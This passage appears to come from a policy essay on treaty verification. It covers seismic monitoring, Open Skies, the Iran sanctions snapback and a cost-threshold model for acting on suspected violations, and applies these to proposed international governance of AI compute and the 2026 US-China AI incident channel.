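The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 deals with the same difficulty by separating data from judgment. Its planned network of 337 stations and laboratories around the world records ground vibrations, sounds in the air and sea, and radioactive particles and gases. A centre in Vienna sends the data to all members that want it, along with bulletins listing each event's time, place and strength. The treaty leaves the final judgment on whether an event was a nuclear explosion to the member states.

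This arrangement works partly because, as SIPRI pointed out, the extra information in seismic data is neither militarily nor commercially sensitive, and is useful to scientists. A sharp satellite picture of a missile base, by contrast, also shows the aircraft, the guards and perhaps a factory next door. It also helps that vibrations from an explosion reach stations in other countries, whether or not the state responsible wants them to.

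The network has had a fairly easy test so far. It detected all six North Korean nuclear explosions, but North Korea announced each one itself, so members hardly had to argue about what the data meant. In a dispute, members could request an on-site inspection, which needs 30 votes on a 51-member council, but only after the treaty enters into force. That requires several more countries, including the United States and China, to ratify it.

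The Open Skies Treaty took a similar approach to photographs. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory at 24 hours' notice. Drell and Stubbs, in *Realizing the Full Potential of the Open Skies Treaty*, count 739 flights between August 2002 and December 2010. People from both the observing and the observed country were on board, both sides could inspect the cameras, and every member could get the pictures. This made it hard for a state to claim afterwards that a picture was forged.

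The Open Skies Treaty limited optical pictures to a resolution of 30 centimetres, about as sharp as commercial satellite images. Its commission decided by consensus, so any member could block better sensors or an interpretation of the rules that it opposed. Members shared their photographs but still disagreed about how to interpret the rules. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021.

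### The Iran sanctions and the reversed veto

In July 2015 the Security Council endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran and agreed to end its sanctions, which were lifted in January 2016. The negotiators knew that Russia or China might later veto any attempt to bring them back, so Resolution 2231 turned the procedure round:

1. A state that is party to the deal tells the Council that Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
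2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it passes none, the old sanctions return automatically.

A veto could therefore block only a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

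Iran, Russia and China said the decision had no legal force. They argued that the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018, and that the three European countries had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's steps for resolving disputes. The Europeans replied that they had begun those steps in January 2020. Iran had a better case about the broken commitments, since the Europeans had kept some sanctions in place in 2023 after the date the deal set for ending them.

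The basic facts about Iran's uranium were hardly in dispute. Iran had enriched it to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%, and said it was entitled to do so because others had broken the deal first. So the procedure has never been tested on a state that denies what inspectors saw.

The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal would handle a disputed report badly, because it removes both the veto over restoring sanctions and any independent judgment of the evidence. A party only had to declare that Iran was in breach, and no agency had to confirm it. A future treaty could require technical inspectors to find a breach before the 30 days begin. This would protect an innocent state from a hostile accuser, but a guilty state could delay the finding by refusing visits.

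An automatic procedure also cannot make states obey the result. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the same procedure, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the UN Security Council's 15 members said it no longer had the right to do so, and most governments ignored the attempt. In 2025 the accusers had a much stronger legal position and more support, but Russia and China refuse to apply the sanctions, so Iran still has two very large trading partners.

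### How sure a government should be before it acts

Iklé's question, "After Detection—What?" (1961), is harder to answer when a government only suspects a violation. Waiting for certainty may take decades, as it did with Syria, and acting on suspicion may punish an innocent state.

Let p be the probability that the accusation is true. C_false is the cost of acting when it is false, and C_miss is the cost of waiting when it is true. Acting is better on average if

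p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Each possible response has its own two costs and so its own threshold. The figures in this table are invented, in arbitrary units:

| Response | C_false | C_miss | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation and take more pictures | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Suspend some export licences for three months | 10 | 30 | 25% |
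| Impose broad sanctions | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Bomb the site | 950 | 50 | 95% |

In the earlier example, the observer put the chance of hidden missile launchers at 69% after a picture and a refused visit. That estimate could justify the first three responses but not the fourth. A government can take the less drastic steps early, without first deciding whether to believe or dismiss the accusation, and hold the more drastic ones until the evidence improves.

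Whether a step can be undone matters as much as the loss it causes. If an inspection will settle the question in one month, suspending licences until then causes about a third of the three-month loss if the accusation is false, and leaving them in place causes about a third if it is true, so the threshold stays at 25%. The loss from bombing is 950 whenever it happens, but the loss from waiting a month might be only 5, so the threshold for bombing rises from 95% to 99.5%. A government may still have a reason to strike early if it faces a deadline, as Israel did at Dair Alzour, because bombing a reactor that is already running can spread radioactive material.

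The threshold also depends on whose losses go into the formula. If the suspended licences cost the accuser 10 and the accused country's companies another 50, a neutral judge would use 60 for C_false, and the threshold would be 67% instead of 25%. Accusers have little reason to count the other side's losses, which is a good argument for outside judges, even slow ones. A neighbour within range of the missiles has far more to lose by waiting than a country an ocean away, which lowers its threshold. The two countries can therefore agree on every picture and still respond differently without either being dishonest.

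Some measures do little harm to an innocent state. The accuser can move its own aircraft off an exposed airfield, ask one specific question, or publish the coordinates so that others can look. If it imposes a penalty on weak evidence, it can set the penalty to expire on a fixed date unless the evidence has grown stronger, so that a mistaken penalty ends without a further decision. Under the Iran procedure, sanctions restored by mistake would stay in place until a new resolution lifted them, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

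### Proposed judges for disputes about compute

No treaty limits compute, so no body is responsible for judging accusations about it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would create such a body. A technical body would coordinate efforts to track chips and monitor their use. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join later, but the draft keeps the council small so that few governments have to agree on a change.

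Both countries would also continue to verify compliance on their own, because Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips. The arrangement would have inspectors, like an international agency, but governments would judge their findings, as in a bilateral commission. If the technical body reported a secret data center in a third country, the United States and China could act together quickly. If it reported one in either of their own countries, the two-member council would probably deadlock, leaving the dispute unresolved, as the SALT commission left the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

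Enforcement in the draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and states could go on to disrupt a forbidden project by other means. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligent AI built too early could cause human extinction. If C_miss is even a thousand times C_false, the action threshold falls to an uncomfortably low 0.1%, and a rumour would be enough to justify action. Anyone who accepts those stakes has a strong reason to want fast, cheap inspections, because the alternative is drastic action on very poor evidence. According to the draft, leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement.

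*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. It would monitor safeguards and also share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear power. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips, a penalty that would not depend on the Security Council. Belfield notes that many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, while the dual-use nuclear goods under export control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

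That would put strong pressure on most countries, but less on China, which is already subject to American chip controls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy while they tried to build their own, according to The Straits Times. He also thought they were probably many years behind, so the pressure may still have some effect for a while.

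The two governments have agreed to something much more modest. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical except that the US statement has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date for the channel and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

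Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The main evidence of a break-in would probably be computer logs held by the companies involved, so a foreign government could check even less for itself than it can with a data center.

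Bessent raised expectations before the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use their dialogue there to share methods for testing AI and create a direct alert channel. After the summit, Bessent announced the unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions. China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The three-way declaration from the same day does not mention AI. By the end of November, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was working.

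Lack of trust is only part of the reason. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines technical knowledge of AI with the authority to make decisions. The American centre that tests advanced models relies on voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot stop a release. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China has no clearly empowered evaluator either. An earlier round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the talks having been run by diplomats and White House generalists.

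An incident channel could still help in a dispute about compute if both sides agreed to use it for that purpose. The accused government could answer questions there before the accuser went public, as governments could in the SALT commission. For now the talks are about accidents and misuse, and chip controls remain a source of friction. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
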